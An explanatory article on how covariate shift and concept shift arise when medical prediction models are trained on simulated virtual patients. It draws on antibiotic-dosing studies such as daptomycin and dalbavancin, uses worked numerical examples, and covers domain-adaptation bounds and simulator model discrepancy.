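# Covariate Shift and Concept Shift Between Simulated and Real-World Data

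## Training on simulated patients and the two ways data can differ

A predictive model in medicine uses facts about a patient, such as age, weight and kidney function, to estimate an outcome, such as how much of a drug will build up in that patient's blood. Developers usually train these models on the records of real patients, but some use simulated patients instead. A simulator generates artificial cases, called virtual patients, from equations, rules or expert judgement. Each virtual patient has inputs and an outcome, called the label, which the model learns to predict. The deployment population is the group of real people on whom doctors later use the model.

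A model trained on virtual patients can make bad predictions for real people for two reasons. One is covariate shift, where the people it is used on have different characteristics (covariates, or inputs) from the virtual patients. They may be older, for example, or have worse kidney function. The other is concept shift, where real people match the virtual patients in every recorded characteristic but still have different outcomes, because the simulator's equations or rules are wrong for them. The two problems need different repairs and different data.

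### How a simulator produces training data

Drug dosing is a good first example because its simulators consist of explicit equations. A population pharmacokinetic model uses equations fitted to patient data to predict drug concentrations and how they vary between people. *Population Pharmacokinetics* (2022), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for drug companies, lists body weight, liver or kidney impairment, genetic variants, food and other medicines among the sources of that variation.

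Two quantities matter most. Clearance is the volume of blood plasma that the body frees of the drug per hour. The AUC, short for area under the curve of drug concentration over time, measures a patient's total exposure. Once a patient on a regular intravenous dose eliminates as much drug each day as he or she receives, the two have a simple relation for most drugs:

AUC over 24 hours = daily dose / clearance

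Daptomycin is an intravenous antibiotic that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning framework for precision dosing of daptomycin*, measured it in 20 infected patients. The median dose was about 500 mg and the median clearance was 0.91 litres per hour. Dividing the dose by the clearance gives about 550 mg·h/L, which is also the group's median exposure (AUC), though medians don't always divide this exactly. A patient with half the clearance would have twice the exposure on the same dose.

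Zhang and colleagues trained their model on patients they simulated from nine published population pharmacokinetic models. They simulated the patients in four steps that most simulators share in some form.

1. **Draw the patient's characteristics.** They created 9,000 virtual patients. Men's weights, for instance, came from a normal distribution with a mean of 75 kg and a standard deviation of 12 kg, cut off at 40 and 120 kg. Creatinine clearance, a standard estimate of kidney function, followed the average and spread in the patients behind each published model.
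2. **Run the equations.** The characteristics go into the pharmacokinetic model, which returns the typical clearance for a person of that kind.
3. **Add variation and noise.** Two people with the same weight and the same kidneys still clear a drug at different rates. As Goutelle and colleagues (2022) explain, a common type of model gives each quantity a typical value, θ, and a random effect, η, that measures how far individuals depart from it. A usual form for one person's clearance is θ × e^η, with a fresh η for each virtual patient. Residual error then covers the remaining difference between predicted and measured concentrations.
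4. **Record the label.** Zhang and colleagues computed ten concentrations over the day after a dose and added up the area beneath them to get the AUC. With ten dosing regimens for each virtual patient, this made 90,000 labelled cases.

A learning algorithm then trains on the pairs of inputs and labels, without access to the equations that produced them. In other fields, clinical rules replace the equations, or doctors invent cases and choose a treatment for each.

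Simulated patients are appealing partly because real labels take a lot of work to collect. Zhang and colleagues needed real AUCs to test their model, and it took more than 1,000 concentration measurements from 39 patients to produce 39 sets of concentration curves. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) lists rare conditions and expensive labels among the reasons clinical models have too little data, and recommends synthetic data as a partial remedy. A simulator can also produce cases that no hospital has recorded. The FDA guidance describes simulating drug exposure under doses that no earlier trial has tested. For daptomycin, each published model covered its own group of patients, and a doctor had to pick the right one. A single model trained on simulated cases from all nine models might spare the doctor that choice.

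### What a simulated test set can measure

Developers normally evaluate a model on a test set, which is data kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues held out 20% of their simulated data as a test set. In the vancomycin study *Application of machine learning combined with population pharmacokinetics to improve individual prediction*, the 1,000 patients used for machine learning and the 250 used for the final assessment came from the same simulated data.

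A test of this kind exposes a model that has memorised its training cases or is too crude to reproduce the simulator's equations. But test error, as Chen and colleagues put it, measures performance on new samples from the data-generating distribution, which here is the simulator's. Suppose the equations put every clearance at half its true value. Every simulated AUC is then double the true one in both the training data and the test labels, so a model that predicts doubled AUCs could score perfectly. A doctor who relied on it to reach a target exposure would give half the dose the patient needs.

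Simulating more patients does not correct the error, because each one inherits it. Detecting it requires information from outside the simulator. The daptomycin model had an average error of 14.8% on simulated test cases and 23.5% in the 20 real infected patients. The real group was small, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arose because simulated data vary less than real data. Still, the simulated test underestimated the error in these patients, and the two figures alone are not enough to tell whether the inputs or the equations were at fault. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, the machine-learning researcher Amos Storkey wrote that only "the most foolhardy practitioner" would use predictions without ever validating them where they are to apply.

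### Covariate shift and concept shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it always splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which patients there are, and P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", describes what happens to a patient with given characteristics. The simulator's first step sets P(X) and the remaining steps set P(Y|X), and either distribution can be wrong.

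Covariate shift is the case where only the first factor differs:

P_sim(X) ≠ P_real(X), while P_sim(Y|X) = P_real(Y|X)

Storkey's example is the five-year risk of lung cancer given a person's smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but, ignoring passive smoking, it does not change the risk for someone whose own habits stay the same.

Covariate shift can also occur when each input looks right on its own. In its guidance, the FDA asks for virtual populations with realistic characteristics and, where developers sample these from distributions, realistic correlations between them. It notes that body weight and creatinine clearance often correlate strongly. Zhang and colleagues drew creatinine clearance independently of weight, so their simulator probably produced some combinations, such as very low weight with very high creatinine clearance, more often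 than they occur in hospital patients.

Concept shift is a difference in the second factor:

P_sim(Y|X) ≠ P_real(Y|X)

For example, two hospitals may treat the same cancer differently, so that patients with identical records at diagnosis have different chances of recurrence. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a study of colorectal cancer that has spread to the liver, gives this cause and a less obvious one: prognostic factors that nobody recorded and that are more common in one group than in the other. If U is such a factor, then

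P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X, U) P(U|X), summed over the values of U

The left side can change because U has become more common, even if the biology, P(Y|X, U), is the same everywhere. So whether a difference counts as covariate shift or concept shift depends partly on what the developers chose to measure. The daptomycin simulator may be an example. One of the nine published models uses body temperature, but Zhang and colleagues could not simulate temperature realistically and held it at a reference value. If fever alters clearance, a ward of feverish patients will have different AUCs from virtual patients with the same recorded inputs. Adding temperature to the inputs would turn that concept shift into a covariate shift.

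Stricter definitions of concept shift require P(X) to stay the same. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define it that way for problems where the inputs cause the outcome, and so do Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered simultaneous changes in both factors rarer and impossible to solve. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), however, calls joint shifts "more common than not" in healthcare. The second view seems closer to the truth for simulators, because developers choose the virtual population and the equations separately, and an error in one doesn't make an error in the other less likely. The looser definition, which allows P(X) to differ too, is therefore more useful here.

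The support of a distribution is the set of inputs to which it gives non-zero probability. P(Y|X) is well defined only inside the support, so simulated and real outcomes can be compared only where the two supports overlap. Zhang and colleagues drew their virtual patients' ages between 18 and 85, but their real infected patients included one aged 11, so there is no simulated outcome to compare with the child's. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined, and impossible to estimate, when supports do not match.

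The computer scientist Shai Ben-David raised a related objection in the 2009 volume. Suppose all the training labels are 1 and all the deployment labels are 0. If the two sets of inputs never overlap, this is consistent with covariate shift, because a single rule could assign 1 in one region and 0 in the other. Nothing learned in the first region would carry over to the second. He argues that the assumption of covariate shift is meaningful only when combined with a restriction on the rule, for instance that it is close to linear.

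### Label shift and concept drift

The joint distribution also factors as P(Y) P(X|Y). Label shift means P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. This assumption suits cases where the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes its symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of preventive measures that make an infection less common without changing how the illness looks in those who catch it.

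Label shift changes P(Y|X). Suppose a symptom appears in 80% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people. If half the population is infected, a person with the symptom has an 89% chance of being infected. If one in ten is infected, the chance falls to 47%. Under the looser definition, this would also count as concept shift. Label shift deserves its own name because it is much easier to correct. Symptom rates among infected and uninfected people stay the same, so only the disease rate needs updating.

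A change in P(Y) is weak evidence of label shift, though, because covariate shift and concept shift usually change P(Y) too (Raschka, *Machine Learning Q and AI*). If a hospital's patients have worse kidney function than the virtual ones, their average AUC on a given dose will be higher, but this is not label shift in the strict sense.

Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) over time. Chen and colleagues cite multiple myeloma, a blood cancer whose one-year relative survival rose from 69% in 1973 to 82% in 2013 as treatment improved. A simulator can have concept shift at release, if its equations never fitted the deployment population, and concept drift later, as medical practice changes.

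### Where the names come from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term "covariate shift" for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Survey statisticians had long known that the way they select a sample changes its distribution, and Shimodaira later described covariate shift as a special case of selection bias.

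The term spread through machine learning with the 2009 volume, which grew out of a workshop at a 2006 conference. Its editors used "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. "Concept drift" is older, dating back at least to a 1986 paper by Jeffrey Schlimmer and Richard Granger. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed replacing it with "concept shift" so that the names would match.

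Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Chen and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which is concept shift under the definitions above. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper by Cieslak and Chawla that uses "covariate shift" for the same change, the reverse of its ordinary meaning.

| What differs | Name | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Covariate shift | Population drift |
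| Outcomes given inputs | Concept shift | Concept drift, functional relation change, class definition change; "label shift" in Chen and colleagues; "covariate shift" in Cieslak and Chawla |
| Outcome rates, with inputs given outcomes fixed | Label shift | Prior probability shift, target shift, change in class distribution |

The confusion matters in practice because a correction designed for one shift can fail on another. A reader who finds a "label shift" method in a medical paper should check which probability it holds fixed before applying it to simulated patients.

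## How each shift becomes prediction error

A model's loss measures how far one prediction falls from one outcome, and its risk is the average loss over a population. Developers who train on virtual patients minimise the risk in the simulator. Patients depend on the risk in the deployment population, which for a model f with loss ℓ is

R_real(f) = Σ P_real(x) r_real(x), where r_real(x) = Σ P_real(y|x) ℓ(f(x), y)

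Here r_real(x) is the average loss, over all outcomes y, for real patients with inputs x. The sum over x then counts each kind of patient according to how common it is. Covariate shift changes P(x), and concept shift changes r(x). Subtracting the simulated risk gives one term for each:

R_real(f) − R_sim(f) = Σ [P_real(x) − P_sim(x)] r_sim(x) + Σ P_real(x) [r_real(x) − r_sim(x)]

The sum with the difference in P(x) is the covariate term, and the sum with the difference in r(x) is the concept term. Either term can be negative, so the two shifts can cancel. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from this two-term split in its method for diagnosing drops in model performance.

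### A kidney-function example

Suppose a simulator of antibiotic treatment has one input, kidney function, which is either normal or reduced. The outcome is underexposure, meaning an AUC too low to treat the infection reliably. Underexposure is more common in patients with normal kidney function because their kidneys clear the drug faster. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Population | Share with reduced function | Underexposure, normal function | Underexposure, reduced function | Overall underexposure |
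|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% |
| Reality, covariate shift only | 70% | 50% | 10% | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22% |
| Reality, both shifts | 70% | 50% | 40% | 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 40% = 43% |

If only the inputs differ, the simulator overstates underexposure by 20 percentage points. Giving it the right proportion of patients with reduced function corrects the estimate completely.

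If the simulator's equations are also wrong, and 40% of patients with reduced function are actually underexposed, the true overall rate is 43%. The simulator's 42% is then almost right, but only because two errors nearly cancel. The simulator includes too few patients with reduced function, which raises the estimate by 20 points, and it predicts too low a rate among them, which lowers the estimate by 21. If a developer corrects only the inputs, the estimate falls from 42% to 22%, and its error grows from 1 point to 21.

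A hospital that compared only the overall rates would find nothing wrong with the simulator. But a doctor treating someone with reduced function would expect a 10% risk of underexposure when the true risk is 40%.

The same problem arises outside medicine. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) considers companies that forecast demand by asking a language model to answer as various consumers. Reweighting can correct for having too many young urban shoppers in the simulated panel, but not for the language model overstating how much those shoppers want to buy.

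### How much each shift contributes

Suppose a model has learned the simulator's rates exactly, so that it predicts 0.5 for normal function and 0.1 for reduced function. If the true rate in a group is p and the prediction is q, the average squared error in that group is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The p(1 − p) part comes from differences between patients that kidney function cannot explain, so no prediction from kidney function alone can remove it. The (p − q)² part comes from predicting the wrong rate.

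In the simulator, the squared error is 0.25 for normal function and 0.09 for reduced function, which averages 0.218. With covariate shift alone, the average falls to 0.138 because patients with reduced function, who are easier to predict, become more common. With both shifts, the error for reduced function rises to 0.33 and the average to 0.306. The total increase of 0.088 is the sum of a covariate term of −0.080 and a concept term of +0.168.

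These contributions depend on which shift comes first in the calculation. If the outcomes change before the inputs, the concept term is +0.048 and the covariate term is +0.040. The total is the same, but covariate shift now appears to raise the error instead of lowering it. A claim that covariate shift caused a certain share of a model's failure is therefore incomplete without the population used for the comparison.

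Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, handle this by comparing outcomes in a shared population made up of the kinds of patient that are common in both datasets. If p(x) and q(x) are the training and deployment proportions, the shared proportion is

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

In the kidney example, 58% of the shared population has normal kidney function and 42% has reduced function. Moving from the simulated to the shared population lowers the error by 0.035, switching to the real outcomes adds 0.100, and moving to the real population adds 0.023. The choice of shared population is still a convention, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, though their conclusions changed little when they tried others. Their method has the practical advantage of comparing simulated and real outcomes only for kinds of patient that occur in both datasets.

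### When covariate shift does harm

If a model predicts the correct rate for every kind of patient, a change in the mix of patients doesn't make its predictions wrong. Its average error can still rise if the new patients are harder to predict, but no other model with the same inputs would do better. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* tests a case close to this ideal by training a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, on data generated by another logistic regression. Because the model had the same form as the true rule, shifting the input distribution had only a minor effect on its error.

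Real models are often misspecified, meaning that no setting of their parameters reproduces the true relationship. Suppose a model cannot use kidney function and must give everyone the same prediction. Trained on the simulator, it predicts 42%. With covariate shift alone, the best single prediction would be 22%, so the model is 20 percentage points too high on average, even though no patient's risk has changed. A misspecified model trades accuracy on some kinds of patient for accuracy on others, and the mix of patients in the training data determines the balance.

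*Simulator Calibration under Covariate Shift with Kernels* (Kisamori, Kanagawa and Yamazaki, 2020) shows the same effect when fitting a simulator to real data. The simulator predicts how long a factory takes to make a given number of products. Above 110 products a day, overloaded workers and machines slow the work sharply, but the simulator cannot represent this. Most of the data came from a trial period with smaller orders, so ordinary fitting gave good predictions below 110 and poor ones above it, where the factory would later operate. Importance weights, which give more weight to training cases whose inputs are common in deployment, shifted the fit towards the larger orders.

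A flexible model can avoid that compromise, but it can't make up for missing data. If the simulator produced only patients with normal kidney function, a model could learn their 50% rate and have no evidence about patients with reduced function. It might predict 50% for them too. If their true rate were 10%, that prediction would be 40 percentage points too high even with no concept shift, and the simulated test data would not reveal the error because it would include no such patients.

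Cai and colleagues used US census data to compare the effects of missing and under-represented groups in training data. The task was to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population. New training data from all ages raised this to 73%. In a separate test, the training data included all ages but too many young people. Accuracy on the general population was 69%, and reweighting the existing data raised it to 80%. Reweighting could not have helped in the same way in the first test, because the training data included no one over 25.

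### Unrecorded variables

An unrecorded variable, like body temperature in the daptomycin simulator, can make a covariate shift look like concept shift. In the kidney example, a genetic variant could account for the whole difference between the 10% rate for reduced function in the simulator and the 40% rate in reality. Suppose the variant gives the body another way to clear the drug, which matters only when the kidneys work poorly. Among patients with reduced function, 55% of those with the variant are underexposed and 5% of those without it, in the simulator and in reality alike. If 10% of the simulated patients with reduced function have the variant and 70% of the real ones do, then

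- simulated rate = 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%
- real rate = 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 5% = 40%

If a developer records only kidney function, the shift appears as concept shift, because patients with the same recorded kidney function have different risks. If the developer also records the variant, only covariate shift remains, which can be corrected by changing how many virtual patients carry the variant. In cancer care, *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* names genomic alterations as one such unrecorded factor.

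Cai and colleagues created an example with real data by leaving education out of their employment model. They trained it in West Virginia, where it was 70% accurate, and applied it in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy fell to 61%, and their method attributed much of the loss to a change in outcomes given the inputs. Adding education and retraining on West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without any training data from Maryland.

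Including more variables can protect a model from a shift, but it does not always help. In *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024) study models that diagnose a disease from a biomarker, such as a heart tracing. They prove that if a further variable, such as body mass index, affects both the disease and the biomarker, a change in that variable's distribution leaves P(disease | biomarker, variable) the same but generally changes P(disease | biomarker). In one of their simulations, the extra variable was present in 40% of the training population. A model that ignored it did worse than random guessing once that share passed 80%, while the shift did not reduce the performance of a model that included it. In another simulation, the variable added so little information that leaving it out hardly mattered.

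The advice reverses when the variable does not cause the disease and is linked to it only through some other factor. That link can differ between populations, so a model that relies on it can do worse than one that ignores the variable. Developers therefore need to know why a variable predicts the outcome before adding it to a simulator.

The way hospitals collect data can have a similar effect. Staff order laboratory tests partly because of what they already suspect, so the absence of a test is also informative. In *DeepJoint*, Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues (2022) point out that a change in testing habits alters the relationship between outcomes and the recorded inputs, even if the relationship between outcomes and a patient's full condition stays the same. A simulator that gives every virtual patient a complete set of test results leaves out this source of shift.

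### A bound on real-world error

Developers often have inputs from real patients before they have outcomes. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out what such inputs can guarantee. Their result covers models that answer yes or no, with error defined as the probability of a wrong answer. Leaving out an allowance for limited sample size, it is

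error_real(h) ≤ error_sim(h) + ½ d + λ

Here h is the trained model, and the other two quantities depend on the set of rules that the learning algorithm can choose from.

- **d, the divergence between inputs.** Take two rules from the set and measure how often they disagree on simulated patients and on real ones. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two frequencies, over all pairs of rules. Estimating it requires no outcomes.
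- **λ, the joint error.** Find the single rule h* whose simulated and real errors have the smallest sum. That sum is λ, and calculating it requires real outcomes.

The proof compares h with h*. The real error of h is at most the real error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on real patients. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on simulated patients, which is at most the sum of their simulated errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

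If λ is large, no available rule works well on both populations, and Ben-David and colleagues conclude that training on the source data alone cannot be expected to produce a good model for the target. They expected the outcome rules to differ little in practice. That may be reasonable in one of their examples, where two groups of email users mostly agree about what is spam, but a simulator's developers need evidence that the simulated and real outcome rules are similar.

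However, a large λ does not prove concept shift. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that under pure covariate shift, λ becomes the combined error of the best rule for a single relationship shared by the simulated and real data. This error can still be large if the available rules are too simple or the outcome is partly random.

The kidney example shows how loose the bound can be. For the rule that predicts no underexposure for anyone, the simulated error is 0.42, ½ d is 0.5 and λ is 0.85, so the bound is 1.77. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this guarantees nothing. If the developers give the simulator the real share of patients with reduced function, d falls to zero and the bound falls to 0.87, but the rule's real error is 0.43 in both cases. λ makes up 0.65 of the remaining bound and would be 0.44 without the concept shift. The bound is more useful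 for identifying sources of error than for predicting the error's size.

### Why matching inputs is not enough

Many methods try to make d small by transforming the inputs until simulated and real cases look alike. This cannot remove λ, which depends on outcomes, and it can make λ larger. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove this with a single numerical input:

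1. Training inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is yes above −½.
2. Deployment inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is yes below 1½.
3. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" makes no errors on either set, so λ is zero.
4. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the deployment inputs puts both sets between 0 and 1. The inputs now match perfectly.
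5. The correct answer is now yes in the upper half for training and yes in the lower half for deployment. Any rule is wrong on exactly one of the two sets at each point, so its two errors always add up to 1.

The transformation removed the difference in inputs by creating a difference in outcomes. A model with no training error would then be wrong on every deployment case. Because the two sets of inputs did not overlap originally, the developers could not have detected this problem from the training data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that successful adaptation cannot be guaranteed without overlap or some other assumption.

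Cai and colleagues found a milder version when classifying land use in satellite images. They tested a method that learns image features that make training and deployment data hard to tell apart. It reduced the loss due to differences in the features but increased the loss due to different outcomes given those features. Overall, it did no better on the newer images than ordinary training.

Later bounds separate the two shifts more cleanly. Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the average difference between the two outcome rules, which is zero under pure covariate shift. That average is not well defined when the supports do not match, so *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* pairs simulated cases with real cases that have similar inputs. The average distance between the paired inputs, with a small adjustment, measures covariate shift, and the average difference between their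 outcome distributions measures concept shift. In its bound, covariate shift has more weight when the model's predictions change quickly with its inputs. The method still needs real outcomes to estimate concept shift.

### Model discrepancy

Statisticians who work with simulators have their own account of how a simulator can be wrong. It dates from 2001, when Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a way to fit a simulator to real data while allowing for errors in its equations. One of their test cases was a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O’Hagan calibration model* (2017) writes the central equation as

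ζ(x) = y_s(x, θ₀) + δ(x)

Here ζ(x) is the real process at inputs x, without measurement error, and y_s is the simulator's output at its best parameter values, θ₀. The model discrepancy, δ(x), is the difference between the two. Calibration (choosing the parameters to fit real data) cannot remove it. *General Bayesian L^2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) similarly describes an inexact model as one that no parameter values can make equal to the real system at all inputs.

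Suppose a simulator assumes that only the kidneys clear a drug, so that

simulated clearance = θ × creatinine clearance

In reality, the liver also removes some of the drug, and the true clearance in litres per hour is 0.30 + 0.006 × creatinine clearance, with creatinine clearance in millilitres per minute. At a creatinine clearance of 100, the true value is 0.90, which the simulator reproduces with θ set to 0.009. At 30, the simulator gives 0.27 instead of 0.48, so on a daily dose of 500 mg it predicts an AUC of about 1,850 mg·h/L instead of 1,040. Setting θ to 0.016 corrects the prediction at 30 but gives 1.6 at 100. In the kidney example, this concept shift would make a simulator calibrated on patients with normal kidneys overestimate drug exposure in patients with reduced function.

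More data from the same kind of patient would not reveal the problem. If every patient had a creatinine clearance near 100, a larger sample would only make the developers more confident that θ is 0.009, although the kidneys' true contribution is 0.006. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2014), a set of lecture slides, uses a straight-line model of a machine whose real output curves slightly to show that ignoring the discrepancy gives wrong parameter values, and that more data increases confidence in them.

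The example also shows that "best" can have two meanings. The 2017 paper takes θ₀ to be the physically true value, here 0.006, which leaves a constant discrepancy of 0.30. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* refers to the simulator's best setting, which could instead mean the value that fits the data most closely. Near 100, that value is 0.009, which leaves a discrepancy close to zero there but a large one at 30. Both versions describe the same reality, so we cannot use data on total clearance to choose between them without further assumptions about θ or δ.

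Model discrepancy is narrower than concept shift, because δ(x) describes an error in the simulator's typical output, while P(Y|X) covers the full range of outcomes. A simulator could predict average clearance correctly at every level of kidney function, so that δ(x) is zero, but make patients too similar to one another. It could then give the wrong proportion of underexposed patients.

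## Drug-dosing models trained on simulated patients

Two recent studies, the daptomycin study by Zhang and colleagues and one on dalbavancin, trained models only on virtual patients and then tested them on hospital patients taking the same antibiotic. The dalbavancin model predicts underexposure, as in the kidney example. On virtual patients from other simulators, its accuracy stayed above 90%, but it missed most of the underexposed patients.

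### When to repeat a dose of dalbavancin

Dalbavancin has a half-life of about 15 days. For long treatments, such as for bone infections, doctors often give two doses of 1,500 mg, one or two weeks apart, and then have to decide when the patient needs a third. *Predicting prolonged dalbavancin exposure using machine learning* (Sayadi, Gregoire and colleagues, 2025) presents models to help with that decision. For each week from the fifth to the eighth, a model predicts whether the patient's dalbavancin concentration will still be adequate.

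The exposure a patient needs depends on the bacteria. The minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC) is the lowest drug concentration that stops a strain from growing in the laboratory. The researchers used a target from experiments in mice, a 24-hour AUC of 111.1 times the MIC, counting only drug not bound to proteins in the blood. About 7% of dalbavancin is unbound, so the total AUC has to be 111.1 / 0.07, or about 1,587 times the MIC. Dividing by 24 hours gives an average concentration of about 66 times the MIC. For a strain with an MIC of 0.06 mg/L, a patient would be underexposed at an average concentration below about 4 mg/L.

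The model's inputs are age, weight, creatinine clearance, the MIC and one drug concentration from just before the second dose. Sayadi and colleagues simulated 5,000 virtual patients for each dosing schedule, using a population pharmacokinetic model that Carrothers and colleagues had fitted to 703 trial patients with skin or bloodstream infections. They removed the highest and lowest 1% of concentrations, which left 9,800 virtual patients across the two schedules. They used three-quarters of these for training and the rest for testing. They compared five algorithms and chose a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes, because it performed best while missing few underexposed patients.

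### Which design choices can cause which shift

The virtual patients' characteristics came from the trials, and trial patients are often younger and healthier than the people who need long antibiotic treatment. The simulated patients had a mean age of 47, a mean weight of 89.5 kg and a mean creatinine clearance of 119 mL/min, adjusted for body size. The researchers tested their models on 31 patients at Limoges University Hospital in France, whose median age was 78, median weight 73 kg and median creatinine clearance 80. This is a large difference in P(X). The supports overlap in age, since the simulator produced some 78-year-olds, but three-quarters of the simulated patients were younger than about 62.

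As in the daptomycin simulator, sampling the inputs independently also produced unrealistic combinations. Kidney function usually declines with age, but a virtual patient of 80 was as likely as one of 20 to have a creatinine clearance of 150. This form of covariate shift may matter more here because the researchers also gave the model ratios, such as creatinine clearance divided by age. *Multidose Dalbavancin Population Pharmacokinetic Analysis for Prolonged Target Attainment* (Baiardi, Cameran Caviglia and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by taking the characteristics of its virtual patients from published data on real people.

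Sayadi and colleagues also left measurement noise out of the simulation, so that the model could learn how patients differ without interference from random error. In the Carrothers model, this residual error is 19.2%, so a patient with a true concentration of 30 mg/L would often have a reading between 24 and 36 mg/L. A model trained on exact values treats each reading as the true concentration. In reality, some patients with a high reading have a lower true concentration, and their risk of later underexposure is higher than in the simulation. The same recorded inputs therefore lead to different outcomes in real and simulated patients, which is concept shift. Noise also spreads out the readings, which causes some covariate shift.

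Leaving out noise can make a model look much better in a simulated test than it would in a clinical one. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure prediction and dose optimization of polymyxin B*, fitted a simulator to 92 blood samples from 20 patients and estimated a proportional residual error of 19.2%. For their simulations, they reduced this error to 0.01% and excluded virtual patients whose exposure fell in the top or bottom 5%. A model given a single concentration, six hours after the dose, then predicted AUC with an R² above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. They tested it only on virtual patients from the same simulator. The result shows that one exact concentration nearly determines the AUC in their equations. The prediction would be much less precise if the concentration reading had an error of 19.2%.

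Albumin, a blood protein that binds dalbavancin, is an example of an unrecorded variable. It affects how the drug spreads through the body in the Carrothers equations, so the researchers simulated it, but they left it out of the model's inputs because hospitals often don't measure it. The model could therefore learn only the average outcome over the simulated albumin levels, which had a mean of 37 g/L. The 30 patients studied by Baiardi and colleagues had a median of 33 g/L. If albumin is lower in the deployment population, the difference will look like concept shift. In *Pharmacokinetics of Dalbavancin in Complicated Staphylococcus aureus Bacteremia*, an analysis of a randomised trial, patients with less albumin had a larger distribution volume and more unbound drug at a given total concentration, which supports this concern.

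An input can have the same name in simulated and real data but be calculated differently. The Carrothers model uses creatinine clearance from the Cockcroft–Gault formula, whereas the hospital values came from a newer formula, CKD-EPI. The two formulas can give different numbers for the same patient, and Sayadi and colleagues did not convert one into the other. A value of 80 in a Limoges record may therefore correspond to a different drug clearance from a value of 80 in the simulator.

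### Accuracy and missed patients

The researchers first tested their models on held-out virtual patients from the Carrothers simulator. For a second test, they pooled new virtual patients generated from two other published models, by Baiardi and colleagues and by Cojutti and colleagues. The week-8 results follow, where sensitivity is the share of underexposed patients that the model identifies.

| Simulator and dosing days | Virtual patients | Underexposed | Identified | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "adequate" |
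|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator, days 1 and 8 | 1,228 | 528 | 436 | 82.6% | 79.7% | 57.0% |
| Training simulator, days 1 and 15 | 1,228 | 342 | 290 | 84.8% | 83.5% | 72.1% |
| Other simulators, days 1 and 8 | 980 | 54 | 8 | 14.8% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Other simulators, days 1 and 15 | 980 | 90 | 5 | 5.6% | 91.1% | 90.8% |

Accuracy rose on the new virtual patients, but sensitivity fell sharply. Sayadi and colleagues describe the performance on these patients as robust, but a rule that classified every patient as adequate, and so never recommended a third dose, would have been slightly more accurate on one schedule and slightly less accurate on the other.

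The reason is that accuracy averages over both kinds of patient:

accuracy = (share underexposed × sensitivity) + (share adequate × specificity)

On the first schedule, only 5.5% of the new patients were underexposed, so missing all of them would lower accuracy by only 5.5 percentage points. Specificity, the share of adequately exposed patients whom the model classifies correctly, rose from 77.6% to 98.7% because the model predicted underexposure for only 2% of the new patients, compared with 48% of those from the training simulator. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 80% for the training simulator's patients and 57% for the new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

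The model's sensitivity to underexposed patients fell from 83% to 15%, and the low number of such patients can't by itself explain the drop. Under pure label shift, underexposed patients become rarer but keep the same characteristics, so a model should still find the same proportion of them. These underexposed patients must have had different inputs from those in training, or different outcomes for the same inputs. Measurement noise was not the cause, since these simulations, too, left it out.

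### Kidney function or different equations

Sayadi and colleagues suggest that underexposure was rarer among the new virtual patients because their kidney function was worse, so they would remove the drug more slowly. That would be covariate shift. But the equations also changed, and the new ones give kidney function a smaller role or none.

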